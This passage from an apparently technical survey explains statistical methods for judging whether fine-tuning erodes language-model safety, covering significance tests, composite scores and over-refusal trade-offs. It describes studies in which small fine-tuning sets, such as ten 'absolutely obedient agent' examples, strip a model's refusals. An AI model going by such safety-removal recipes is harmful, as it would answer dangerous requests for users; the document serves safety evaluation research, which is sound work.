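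The 10-point gap is hard to interpret because overall accuracy had fallen to 53%, on a task where guessing scores about 50%. If a model has forgotten a task completely, every group ends near the guessing level, and the group that started highest shows the largest drop. Reports of biased forgetting should therefore include each group's starting and final accuracy.

Later work has found that losses also vary between individual safety examples and between languages. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) counts how often a model forgets each of its safety examples when a tenth of the fine-tuning data is harmful. The examples forgotten most often were largely the same across fine-tuning tasks, so an evaluator may be able to identify them in advance with a trial run on substitute data. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites a finding by Hawkins and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning changes safety by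 different amounts in different languages. A customer who fine-tunes a model in German and tests its refusals only in English could miss a loss.

### Is a 5.8-point loss real?

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on science, German and code, its ASR rose from 52.1% to 57.9%, or from 125 harmful answers to 139. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.579\times0.421}{240}}=0.032$$

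for the later rate, or 3.2 points. It is about the same for M0. If the two tests had used different requests, the errors would combine to

$$\sqrt{3.2^2+3.2^2}\approx4.5\ \text{points}$$

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. The difference here would have to be at least 8.9 points, so the averages alone don't establish that Mistral lost anything.

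However, the two checkpoints answered the same requests, so a more sensitive test is possible. Requests where both gave the same kind of answer don't help determine which checkpoint is safer. Let $b$ be the number of answers that went from safe to harmful and $c$ the number that went from harmful to safe. If training had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split between $b$ and $c$ at least as uneven as the one observed.

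If 14 requests became harmful and none became safe, the probability is $2\times0.5^{14}$, or about 1 in 8,000. This is the exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare language models in Yiddish. For larger counts there is an approximation, given for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026):

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 50 requests became harmful and 36 became safe, the net loss is again 14, but $\chi^2$ is $13^2/86=1.97$. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 flips and the approximation for more.

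Both patterns are compatible with Mistral's published totals. The model gave 125 harmful answers at M0, 175 at M2 and 139 at M3, so the answers to at least 50 requests became harmful by M2, and the answers to at least 36 stopped being harmful by M3. If only those minimum numbers changed and the 36 were among the 50, M3 differs from M0 by 14 losses (answers that became harmful) and no gains. If the 36 were instead requests that M0 had already answered harmfully, M3 has 50 losses and 36 gains. The labels that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado released would show which pattern occurred.

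The same counts give a standard error for the change:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The standard error is 1.5 points when 14 answers flip in one direction and none flip back, and 3.8 points when 50 flip one way and 36 the other. The 95% confidence intervals for the rise in ASR are 2.9 to 8.8 points and −1.7 to 13.4 points, respectively. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general formula, due to Miller, that uses the difference in score on each question and also works for graded harmfulness scores or averages of several answers.

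### How large a change must be

The more answers flip, the larger a net loss has to be for a test to detect it. The table gives approximate values for a test with 240 requests. The third column is the true loss that this test would detect four times out of five, and the last column is the number of requests needed to detect a 5-point loss that often.

| Share of answers that flip | Smallest significant loss | Loss detected 80% of the time | Requests needed for a 5-point loss |
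|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 160 |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 5.7 points | 310 |
| 20% | 5.7 points | 8.1 points | 630 |
| 40% | 8.0 points | 11.4 points | 1,250 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised ASR by more than 10 points in eleven of the twelve Mistral and Llama-3-8B runs, and these increases would be significant even if 40% of the answers had flipped. Only the twelfth run's 5.8-point rise is in doubt. But a non-significant result isn't evidence that the model kept its alignment, because with 240 requests and 20% of answers flipping, a test would miss a true 5-point loss more than half the time.

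*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when only the averages are available. With one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For Mistral that is about 3.2 points, which puts the threshold at 6.3 points, just above the 5.8-point rise. Wang derived the rule from tests with correct answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, so it may not hold for refusal. Two checkpoints of one model might also differ less than the models he compared.

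He separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having tested one set of questions rather than another. Averaging $K$ answers per question reduces only the prediction noise:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}$ are the variances of the paired difference due to the choice of requests and to randomness in the model's answers. In most of Wang's comparisons, the second source, prediction noise, was larger. If the variances were 0.05 and 0.20, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 240 requests would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. A 5.8-point loss would then be significant, with no new requests needed.

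Data noise matters whenever the claim is about harmful requests in general. Rerunning the same 240 requests shows how much the answers vary, but not whether a different 240 would have given the same result.

### Training seeds

A paired test compares two particular models, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone repeated the training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another, with the same data and settings. Testing more requests doesn't average this variation away, because a seed affects the whole model and can change many answers at once.

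A claim about a training method or a dataset therefore needs several runs. Over the three seeds that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used for the order code, German, science, final ASR averaged 75.3% for Mistral and 41.0% for Llama, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the average, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. The rise from M0 was

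$$75.3-52.1\pm4.3\times\frac{1.3}{\sqrt3}=23.2\pm3.2\ \text{points}$$

for Mistral and $35.2\pm6.2$ points for Llama. Both are clearly real for this order and these 240 requests. The 5.8-point rise comes from a single run, so even a convincing paired test would show only that this copy of Mistral got worse. With a second seed, the Mistral runs that ended with code had an average final ASR of 66.9%, compared with 62.5% for the first seed.

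### The best of ten noisy scores

The forgetting measure subtracts the present score from the best earlier one, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If ten earlier checkpoints and the present one are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of the ten earlier scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, while the present score has no such bias. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the measure would on average show 4.9 points of forgetting in a model that had forgotten nothing. With three earlier checkpoints, the bias is 0.85 standard errors, or 2.7 points.

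These figures are too high if every checkpoint answers the same requests. An unusually easy set of requests raises all the scores, so that part of the error cancels out when checkpoints are compared. If it accounts for half the variance and prediction noise for the other half, the bias with ten checkpoints falls to about 3.5 points, which is still large enough to be mistaken for a real loss.

Some versions of the measure can't be negative, even by chance. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) includes the final checkpoint in the search for the peak, so chance variation in scores biases forgetting upward, and averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the bias. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the best checkpoint on one half of the requests and calculating the loss on the other half, or by comparing with M0, which wasn't chosen for its high score.

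Reporting the worst-affected group creates the same bias. With 13 equally affected groups, the largest measured loss is on average 1.67 standard errors above the true one. If Ung and colleagues' 4,455 test statements were spread evenly, each group had about 340, and the standard error of its loss was roughly 3 points. Chance could then account for about 5 of the 10 points in their largest gap. The similar rankings after different capability tasks suggest that some of the difference is real, but every ranking used the same statements. Testing the worst-affected groups on new statements would be a better check.

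## Combining several properties in one number

An evaluation of refusal, over-refusal, honesty and values can produce a dozen scores for every checkpoint, and someone still has to act on them. A customer has to choose one model, a researcher wants to say which protective method works best, and an automatic alarm either triggers or doesn't. Many people therefore compute a composite score, usually a weighted average:

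$$C_k=\sum_p w_p\,g_{k,p},\qquad \sum_p w_p=1$$

Here $g_{k,p}$ is the score of checkpoint $k$ on property $p$, where higher is always better, and $w_p$ is the property's weight. The composite does not change if the model loses one point on property $a$ and gains $w_a/w_b$ points on property $b$.

Combining several properties in one number only makes sense if a point means about the same on every scale, the weights reflect how much each property matters, and a gain on one property makes up for a loss on another. The average of word overlap and a judge's grade in *LifeAlign* fails the first condition. Percentages may not be comparable either. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method changed safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did. Rankings in the middle of the table were unstable, especially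 for models fine-tuned for a particular domain.

Giving every property equal weight is also a choice. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that merging over-refusal and under-refusal into one number sets how much each error counts relative to the other and assumes that a certain share of requests are unsafe. A permissive model scores better when most of the test requests are harmless, and a cautious model when most are harmful.

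### SafeAnchor's composite

The safety score in *SafeAnchor* is an average of three percentages with equal weights:

$$\text{Safety}=\frac{\text{refusal}+\text{truthfulness}+(100-\text{bias})}{3}$$

Refusal is the share of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that the model refuses, truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score, and bias is the BBQ score. Guo, Wu and Yiu report only the composite, even in the appendices, so readers can't see which part changed.

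The released Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 91.4 across the three parts, so they add up to 274.2. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, its truthfulness must have been at least 74.2. Published figures are much lower. *Llama 2* (2023), the developer's paper on the model, reports that 60.6% of its TruthfulQA answers were true and 57.0% were both true and informative. With a truthfulness of 60.6, the composite could be at most 86.9. None of the four sizes of the chat model gave more than 70.0% true answers. On a multiple-choice version of the test, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) gives the 7-billion-parameter chat model 0.45.

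Mistral's starting score of 88.7 requires a refusal rate of at least 66.1%, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 responded safely to only 47.9% of their HarmBench requests. A different version of the model, a different judge or different requests could explain the gap.

Low composite scores are also hard to explain. After ordinary LoRA training on five subjects, Llama's composite was 24.9, so its three parts add up to 74.7. If the model still refused about 20% of harmful requests, as Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest, its bias score was at least 45, even if none of its answers were truthful. In *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test to Spanish and Catalan, several pretrained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters had much lower bias scores, equivalent to between 2 and 13.

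Nor would a badly damaged model necessarily score as biased. For questions whose text settles the answer, *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) gives the BBQ score as

$$\text{bias}=2\times\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{all answers except ``unknown''}}-1$$

A model that guesses picks the stereotyped answer about half the time, so its bias score is near zero. It would get nearly full marks on the bias component, and its composite would be at least about 33. The bias score runs from −100% to 100%, with zero meaning no bias, so subtracting the raw score from 100 would rate a model biased against the stereotypes above an unbiased one. The formula needs to subtract the absolute value instead.

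Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored TruthfulQA and BBQ in unusual ways that account for all this. But until they publish the separate scores, readers can't tell which behaviours make up the 93.2% of safety that the method retained. The composite fell by 6.2 points over three subjects, a total of 18.6 points across its three parts. If the alarm kept refusal within 5% of its starting rate, refusal lost at most 5 of those points, and truthfulness and bias together lost at least 13.6. In that case, the method protected refusal better than the 93.2% figure suggests and the other two properties worse.

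The composite also doesn't measure over-refusal. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful, though not informative, and a model that always answers "unknown" shows no bias. Depending on how the tests were scored, a model that declined every question could get close to 100. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested general knowledge and conversation separately. Those tests would detect such a model, but not one that refuses only borderline requests.

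### The replay experiment

The running example shows what happens when over-refusal is included. For their three protective methods, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers. They kept only prompts that M0 already handled correctly. During each task, training minimized

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{answers}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

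$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, and $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the same kind of loss on the stored answers. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and M0's on the stored examples. Logits are the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Supervised replay sets $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, distillation sets $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, and the combined method sets both to 1.

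The results are percentages averaged over three task orders. The difficult harmless questions mentioned earlier come from OR-Bench-hard. The harmless questions in XSTest are much easier to recognize as harmless.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, M0 | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
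| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, M0 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Adding distillation to supervised replay reduced over-refusal in both models, but it raised the attack success rate (ASR) in Mistral from 1.0% to 7.1%.

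The replay runs took more updates than ordinary fine-tuning, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated ordinary fine-tuning with the same batches and number of updates. Average ASR changed by at most 3.3 points and over-refusal by at most 2.9, so the extra updates don't explain the large differences. Scores on the customer's tasks don't reveal these differences. For example, Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method.

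### Four models with nearly the same average

Averaging the share of harmful requests answered safely and the share of OR-Bench-hard questions answered gives Mistral these scores:

- M0: 67.5
- Supervised replay: 66.3
- Distillation: 67.6
- Both: 66.2

The four averages lie within 1.4 points of one another, which is less than the standard error of M0's average (about 1.8 points). Yet ASR ranges from 52.1% to 1.0% and over-refusal from 13.0% to 66.4%, so someone choosing by the average would miss these large differences.

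The near-tie arises because, on this model and these tests, each method gained about one point of safety for each point of over-refusal it added, and with equal weights the two roughly cancel. Other models may not show this pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores among seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

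On Llama the average is misleading as a measure of alignment. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 75.3, well above M0's 60.9 and every protected model, even though it raised ASR from 5.8% to 38.3%. The average rose because fine-tuning also stopped most of the unnecessary refusals.

Switching only the harmless questions to XSTest, with the same models, reverses that result. Llama's ordinary fine-tuning drops to last place with 79.1, against 94.7 for M0. The near-tie on Mistral also disappears, with M0 at 71.6, distillation at 72.7, supervised replay at 85.5 and the combined method at 87.8.

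### Other ways to combine the scores

The simplest alternative is to list each property's change from M0 without combining the scores. The table lists these changes for Mistral, using OR-Bench-hard, and adds two rules that give more weight to a model's weaker score.

| Training of Mistral | Change on harmful requests | Change on harmless requests | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
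| M0 | | | 67.5 | 64.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −17.5 | +9.1 | 63.3 | 54.1 | 30.4 |
| Supervised replay | +51.1 | −53.4 | 66.3 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Distillation | +5.4 | −5.1 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| Both | +45.0 | −47.5 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 39.5 |

Reporting the change in each property separately shows what each method did, but not the level M0 started from, and readers must choose between the models themselves. With six properties, five methods and several task orders, the list also becomes so long that authors can emphasize whichever results suit them.

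The minimum is the model's worst score, so gains on other properties can't make up for a loss on that one. But it ignores changes in the other properties unless one of them falls below it. For Llama with the combined method, the minimum is 27.7, which comes from over-refusal, so ASR could rise from 1.4% to 72.3% without changing it.

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. It falls to zero if either score does, so a very low score is hard to offset. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that high income would no longer fully compensate for poor health or education. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of safety and compliance, which penalizes low scores even more heavily. On the Mistral data, the minimum, the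 geometric mean and the harmonic mean all give the same ranking, with distillation first.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to use a geometric mean. Multiplying every model's result on one test by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. This matters for retention ratios, which divide each score by M0's. Supervised replay has a ratio of 207% on harmful requests and 39% on harmless ones. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 123%, the highest of any method, although the method's average score was slightly below M0's. Their geometric mean is 89%, and ranking the methods by the geometric mean of their ratios gives the same order as using the geometric mean of their raw scores.

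However, the geometric mean has a serious weakness for rates, because its ranking can depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The geometric mean of Mistral's two error rates, where lower is better, is 8.1 for supervised replay, 16.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 20.7 for the combined method, 26.0 for M0 and 29.1 for distillation. Compared with the ranking by success rates, distillation falls from first to last and supervised replay rises from fourth to first. An arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way.

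None of these rules solves the problem with Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning has a geometric mean of 74.1 and a minimum of 61.7, while the other Llama models reach at most 52.3 and 27.7. M0's worst score was for over-refusal, so rules that emphasize the worst score favour the training that reduced over-refusal.

### Separating caution from discrimination

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognizing them or because it has become more willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $F$ the refusal rate on harmless ones, then

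$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.975)=1.96$. A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions a deployer puts before a conversation. Every model refused more readily under prompts that emphasized refusal (average $c$ of 0.30) than under prompts that emphasized answering (average $c$ of 0.55). Discrimination changed much less and differed significantly between only a few types of prompt. Three of the models were leading commercial ones, but they received only 28 to 30 requests each.

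If we treat every safe response as a refusal, the Mistral results become:

| Training of Mistral | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Supervised replay | 1.90 | −1.37 |
| Distillation | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Both | 1.20 | −0.87 |

These two numbers describe the differences much better than the average. Supervised replay made Mistral far more likely to refuse, and apparently better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The second finding is fragile, because an ASR of 1.0% means only two or three harmful answers out of 240. If the ASR were 3%, $d'$ would be 1.46. $d'$ also depends on which harmless questions are used. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 0.98 to 1.52 on OR-Bench-hard but lowered it from 3.24 to 2.11 on XSTest.

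### Required levels and unbeaten models

An evaluator can instead set a required level for each property and reject any model that misses one. If Mistral may comply with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 50% of the OR-Bench-hard questions, none of the five versions passes, which the average doesn't show.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried the combined method on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless stored examples. The model just passed in one task order, with an ASR of 7.9% and over-refusal of 50.0%, but failed in another, with 13.8% and 48.0%. A pass or fail doesn't show how close the result was. With 500 harmless questions, an over-refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the passing model could easily fail a repeat of the test. Required levels also don't rank the models that pass, since an ASR of 9.9% counts the same as 1.0%.

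Another approach is to discard a model only if some other model is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The models that remain are called Pareto-optimal. For example, Alssum and colleagues compared methods after fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. Their method of keeping internal representations close to the safe model's had an ASR of 2.1% and an over-refusal rate of 1.4%. Replay with distillation had rates of 5.9% and 8.9%, and Lisa had 6.6% and 8.5%. The first method is better on both measures, so it ranks above the other two whatever the weights.

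Ordinary fine-tuning is also unbeaten in that comparison, despite an ASR of 78.3%, because it refused only 1.0% of harmless prompts. An unbeaten model can therefore still be unacceptable. On Mistral, all five versions are unbeaten, so the rule eliminates none of them. On Llama, the combined method beats distillation and M0, although its margin over M0 on over-refusal is only 0.1 points. Adding XSTest as a third property makes all five Llama versions unbeaten too. The rule generally removes fewer models as an evaluator measures more properties.

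The comparison between methods can also change with the training data. When Alssum and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples in their mathematics data from 10% to 20%, the ASR of the method that had performed best on film reviews rose from 2.7% to 55.6%, while the ASR of replay with distillation rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Weights from estimated harm

Weights are easier to defend if they come from the consequences of each error. Suppose a share $q$ of requests is harmful, a harmful answer costs $c_H$, and an unnecessary refusal costs $c_R$. The expected cost per request is

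$$q\,c_H\times\mathrm{ASR}+(1-q)\,c_R\times\text{over-refusal rate}$$

For Mistral, supervised replay lowers ASR by 45.7 points compared with distillation and raises over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 48.3. It is therefore the better choice if

$$\frac{c_H}{c_R}>1.06\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If half of the requests are harmful, a harmful answer has to be only slightly worse than an unnecessary refusal. If 10% are harmful, it has to be about 10 times as bad, and if 1% are, about 105 times. With XSTest, the last figure falls to about 44. Many people would consider help with a poisoning more than 105 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, but they might not say the same of a rude joke, so the weights should differ by type of request.

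Most harmless requests don't look dangerous, so neither test measures the over-refusal rate in ordinary use. *Llama 2* reports false refusals for at most 0.05% of ordinary prompts but 15 to 27% of a borderline set. A realistic calculation needs separate rates for ordinary and borderline requests and an estimate of how common each is. A single expected cost can look more precise than it is, because the cost ratio is partly a moral judgement and the share of harmful requests may change after release.

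### When a composite is useful

Despite these problems, a composite can detect a small loss spread over many properties. Suppose a model loses 4 points on each of three properties, and each loss is measured independently with a standard error of 3 points. None of the three losses is significant on its own. Their average is also 4 points, but its standard error is only 1.7, so the average loss is significant.

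A composite score also works well when the differences between methods are large. In *SafeAnchor*, ranking eight methods by composite score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by refusal under adversarial attack, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The proposed method scored 85.2 and ordinary LoRA scored 43.6, a gap that is unlikely to depend on the exact weights. If researchers fix the formula before testing, they also can't choose the most flattering property afterwards.

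A composite score is a poor basis for an alarm, though, because averaging dilutes a loss on one property. With three equally weighted parts and a starting composite of 91.4, refusal could fall by up to 13.7 points without triggering an alarm set at a 5% drop in the composite, if the other parts stayed the same.

Anyone who publishes a composite score can check how much it depends on the weight given to each property. *aiXamine* (2026) re-ranked models under six sets of priorities, representing different kinds of users, and under 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier changed.

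In the same check on Mistral with OR-Bench-hard, ordinary fine-tuning ranks first if the weight on harmful requests is below 34%, M0 from 34 to 49%, distillation from 49 to 51%, and supervised replay above that. Distillation wins at equal weights, but only within a range of weights less than 3 percentage points wide.

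## When a good retention score misleads

Reporting each property separately avoids the problems of a composite score, but a separate score can still look good or bad for reasons that have little to do with alignment. For example, a model may have learned too little from the fine-tuning to forget anything, or it may recognize the test.

### Methods that learn too little to forget

Li and colleagues compared eight methods on the six alignment tasks of *LifeAlign*. One of them, L2P ("learning to prompt"), learns a small pool of artificial prompts to add to the input. By the judge's grades, it had the best backward transfer (BWT), +3.26, but also the lowest final score, 34.04. O-LoRA had the worst backward transfer, −18.28, yet its final score of 48.66 was the third best.

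The two rankings can differ this much because backward transfer is only one part of the final average:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{N,j}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{j,j}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{BWT}$$

The first term on the right is the average score immediately after learning each task, and the second is the change due to later training. The scores in the table for performance immediately after learning come from this formula.

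| Method | Average right after learning | BWT | Final average | Average over all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 31.3 | +3.3 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| O-LoRA | 63.9 | −18.3 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| *LifeAlign* | 56.3 | +1.3 | 57.4 | 53.9 |

O-LoRA's scores fell a lot, but they started so high that it still finished almost 15 points above L2P. L2P averaged only 31.9 on the first five tasks right after learning them, so even total forgetting would have given it a backward transfer of only −31.9.

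The last column, which averages scores over all checkpoints, is misleading in a different way. O-LoRA has the highest average of any method because the average includes early checkpoints, from before most of the forgetting. Its final model scores almost 9 points lower than *LifeAlign*'s.

Scores on new tasks show when a method learns too little. On truthfulness, the last task, intransigence (how far a method scores below the model trained on all six tasks together) was 8.3 points for O-LoRA and 40.1 for L2P.

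Ruellan and Benavides-Prado can rule out too little learning as the explanation for their replay results, because Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 at M0 to more than 53 with every method.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, a protective method that edits the parameter updates after ordinary fine-tuning has finished. It compares each update with the change that alignment training originally made to the model. If the two don't match well enough, it keeps mainly the part of the update that lies in the same directions as the alignment change. With the matching threshold at 0.5, Mistral's attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on code, German and science was 77.5%. With the threshold at 1.0, which makes the method edit every update, ASR was 50.4%, slightly below M0's 52.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test the customer's tasks on the edited models, so they can't rule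 out that this apparently excellent retention came partly from removing what the model had just learned.

### Forgetting that a few examples reverse

A bad retention score can also mislead. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a model often keeps its knowledge of an old task and loses only the ability to apply it. To test this, they invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. In the first 150 updates of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

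They then took checkpoints from the last stage, trained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. This training could remind the model how to answer, but it couldn't supply the facts needed for the other half, because nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and to 96% for the final one. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts, despite its low score on the old questions before this training.

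Zheng and colleagues saw a similar recovery, without any practice on the old task, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight TRACE tasks. The model scored 71.3% on classifying central bank statements right after learning to do so, 0% after training on science questions, and 62.4% after the next task, arithmetic. Backward transfer for the classification task was −71.3 points after the science questions and −8.8 after arithmetic.

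Their safety experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused every harmful request in the AdvBench test set. They trained it on ten examples in which the assistant calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. After ten updates, the model failed to refuse 99.8% of the harmful requests. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests from outside AdvBench, and trained the damaged model on these ten examples for ten passes. The failure rate dropped to 0.77%.

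Zheng and colleagues conclude that the obedience training had suppressed the model's safety behaviour without erasing it. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with ten examples. But the evidence for suppression is weaker here than in the experiment with invented people, because refusing is much easier to learn than 100,000 birthdays. A model with no safety training might also start refusing harmful requests after ten examples, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test one.

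The repaired model may also have learned to refuse too much. One of the ten repair examples asks how to *legally* evict a tenant, and the answer is a refusal to explain how to do it illegally. A model that learned to refuse everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench, so a test of recovery also needs harmless requests.

### Counting the cost of recovery

The experiment suggests a further measure, the amount of retraining needed to restore the score. Let $g_{k,a}(n)$ be the score on property $a$ after checkpoint $k$ has trained on $n$ repair examples, and let $\tau$ be the shortfall from M0 that the evaluator will accept. The cost of recovery is

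$$c_k=\min\{\,n: g_{k,a}(n)\ge(1-\tau)\,R_{0,a}\}$$

For refusal, the evaluator should also require that over-refusal be no worse than at M0. The repair examples and training settings must be the same for every model, because a higher learning rate or better examples would reduce the amount of training needed for repair.

The cost means little without a control. A suitable one is the pretrained model after the same customer fine-tuning, which has never had the developer's alignment training. If it needs $c_u$ examples to reach the same level, the share of the work that the earlier alignment training saves is

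$$\text{savings}_k=1-\frac{c_k}{c_u}$$

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the safe-response rate of two models from 95% to 30%, so both have a backward transfer of −65 points. The first recovers after 10 examples, while the second needs 1,000, as many as a control model that never had alignment training. Savings relative to the control are 99% for the first model and zero for the second. The first had kept nearly everything required for refusing, while the second's earlier alignment training did not help it relearn.

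Customers can use backward transfer to judge how the model behaves now, and developers can use recovery effort to judge how hard it would be to fix. Being easy to fix doesn't make the first model any safer in the meantime, because it helps people who ask for help with a crime just as often as the second does.

If a model recovers its alignment in only a few updates, it may also lose it again easily. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, about ten updates were enough to remove the refusals and about ten to restore them. A repaired model and M0 could have the same score but differ in how well they resist the next round of fine-tuning. An evaluator can check this by running the harmful fine-tuning on both and counting the updates until each one fails.

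Zheng and colleagues also found that freezing the model's bottom six layers during the obedience training kept the failure rate at 1.15%. The new task was obedience, so the low rate could again mean that the model learned too little. The five answers they print from this model are all refusals, and none uses the obedient persona. A test on harmless instructions would show whether the model had learned the persona at all.

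### Prompts that resemble the training data

Protective methods often train on stored harmful requests paired with refusals. If the test requests are similar, a model can score well by recognizing a familiar kind of prompt. Evaluators can check for this by first searching the stored examples for test prompts, including reworded copies, and then comparing results on several test sets that the method didn't draw on.

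Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their 500 stored examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Besides HarmBench, they tested the final models on three other public sets of harmful requests. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for M0 and the averages for the final models over all six task orders. "Combined" means supervised replay with distillation.

| Test set | Mistral, M0 | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, combined | Llama, M0 | Llama, ordinary | Llama, combined |
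|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 33.5 | 1.1 |
| AdvBench | 35.8 | 66.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 41.0 | 73.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 0.2 |
| OR-Bench-toxic | 43.1 | 75.8 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 28.6 | 4.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models less safe on all four sets, so the losses aren't limited to HarmBench. The combined method's gains on Mistral also extend beyond HarmBench, since it removed between 81% and 98% of M0's harmful answers on each set.

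The results for Llama are less clear. With the combined method, its rate ended below M0's on three sets but slightly above it on OR-Bench-toxic, at 4.7% compared with 4.1%. The standard deviation over the six orders was 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.9% to 5.5% for the average. M0's rate lies inside that interval, so there is no good evidence that the model got worse. But someone who had tested only on HarmBench would have reported that the method made Llama safer than its developer had, and OR-Bench-toxic doesn't support that. On all four sets, the method did prevent most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

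The four sets are still similar, since all contain fixed requests in English and the same classifier judged every answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say they didn't test attacks that adapt to the model or harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. A stricter test would keep a whole category, such as requests about weapons, out of the stored examples and then measure refusals in that category.

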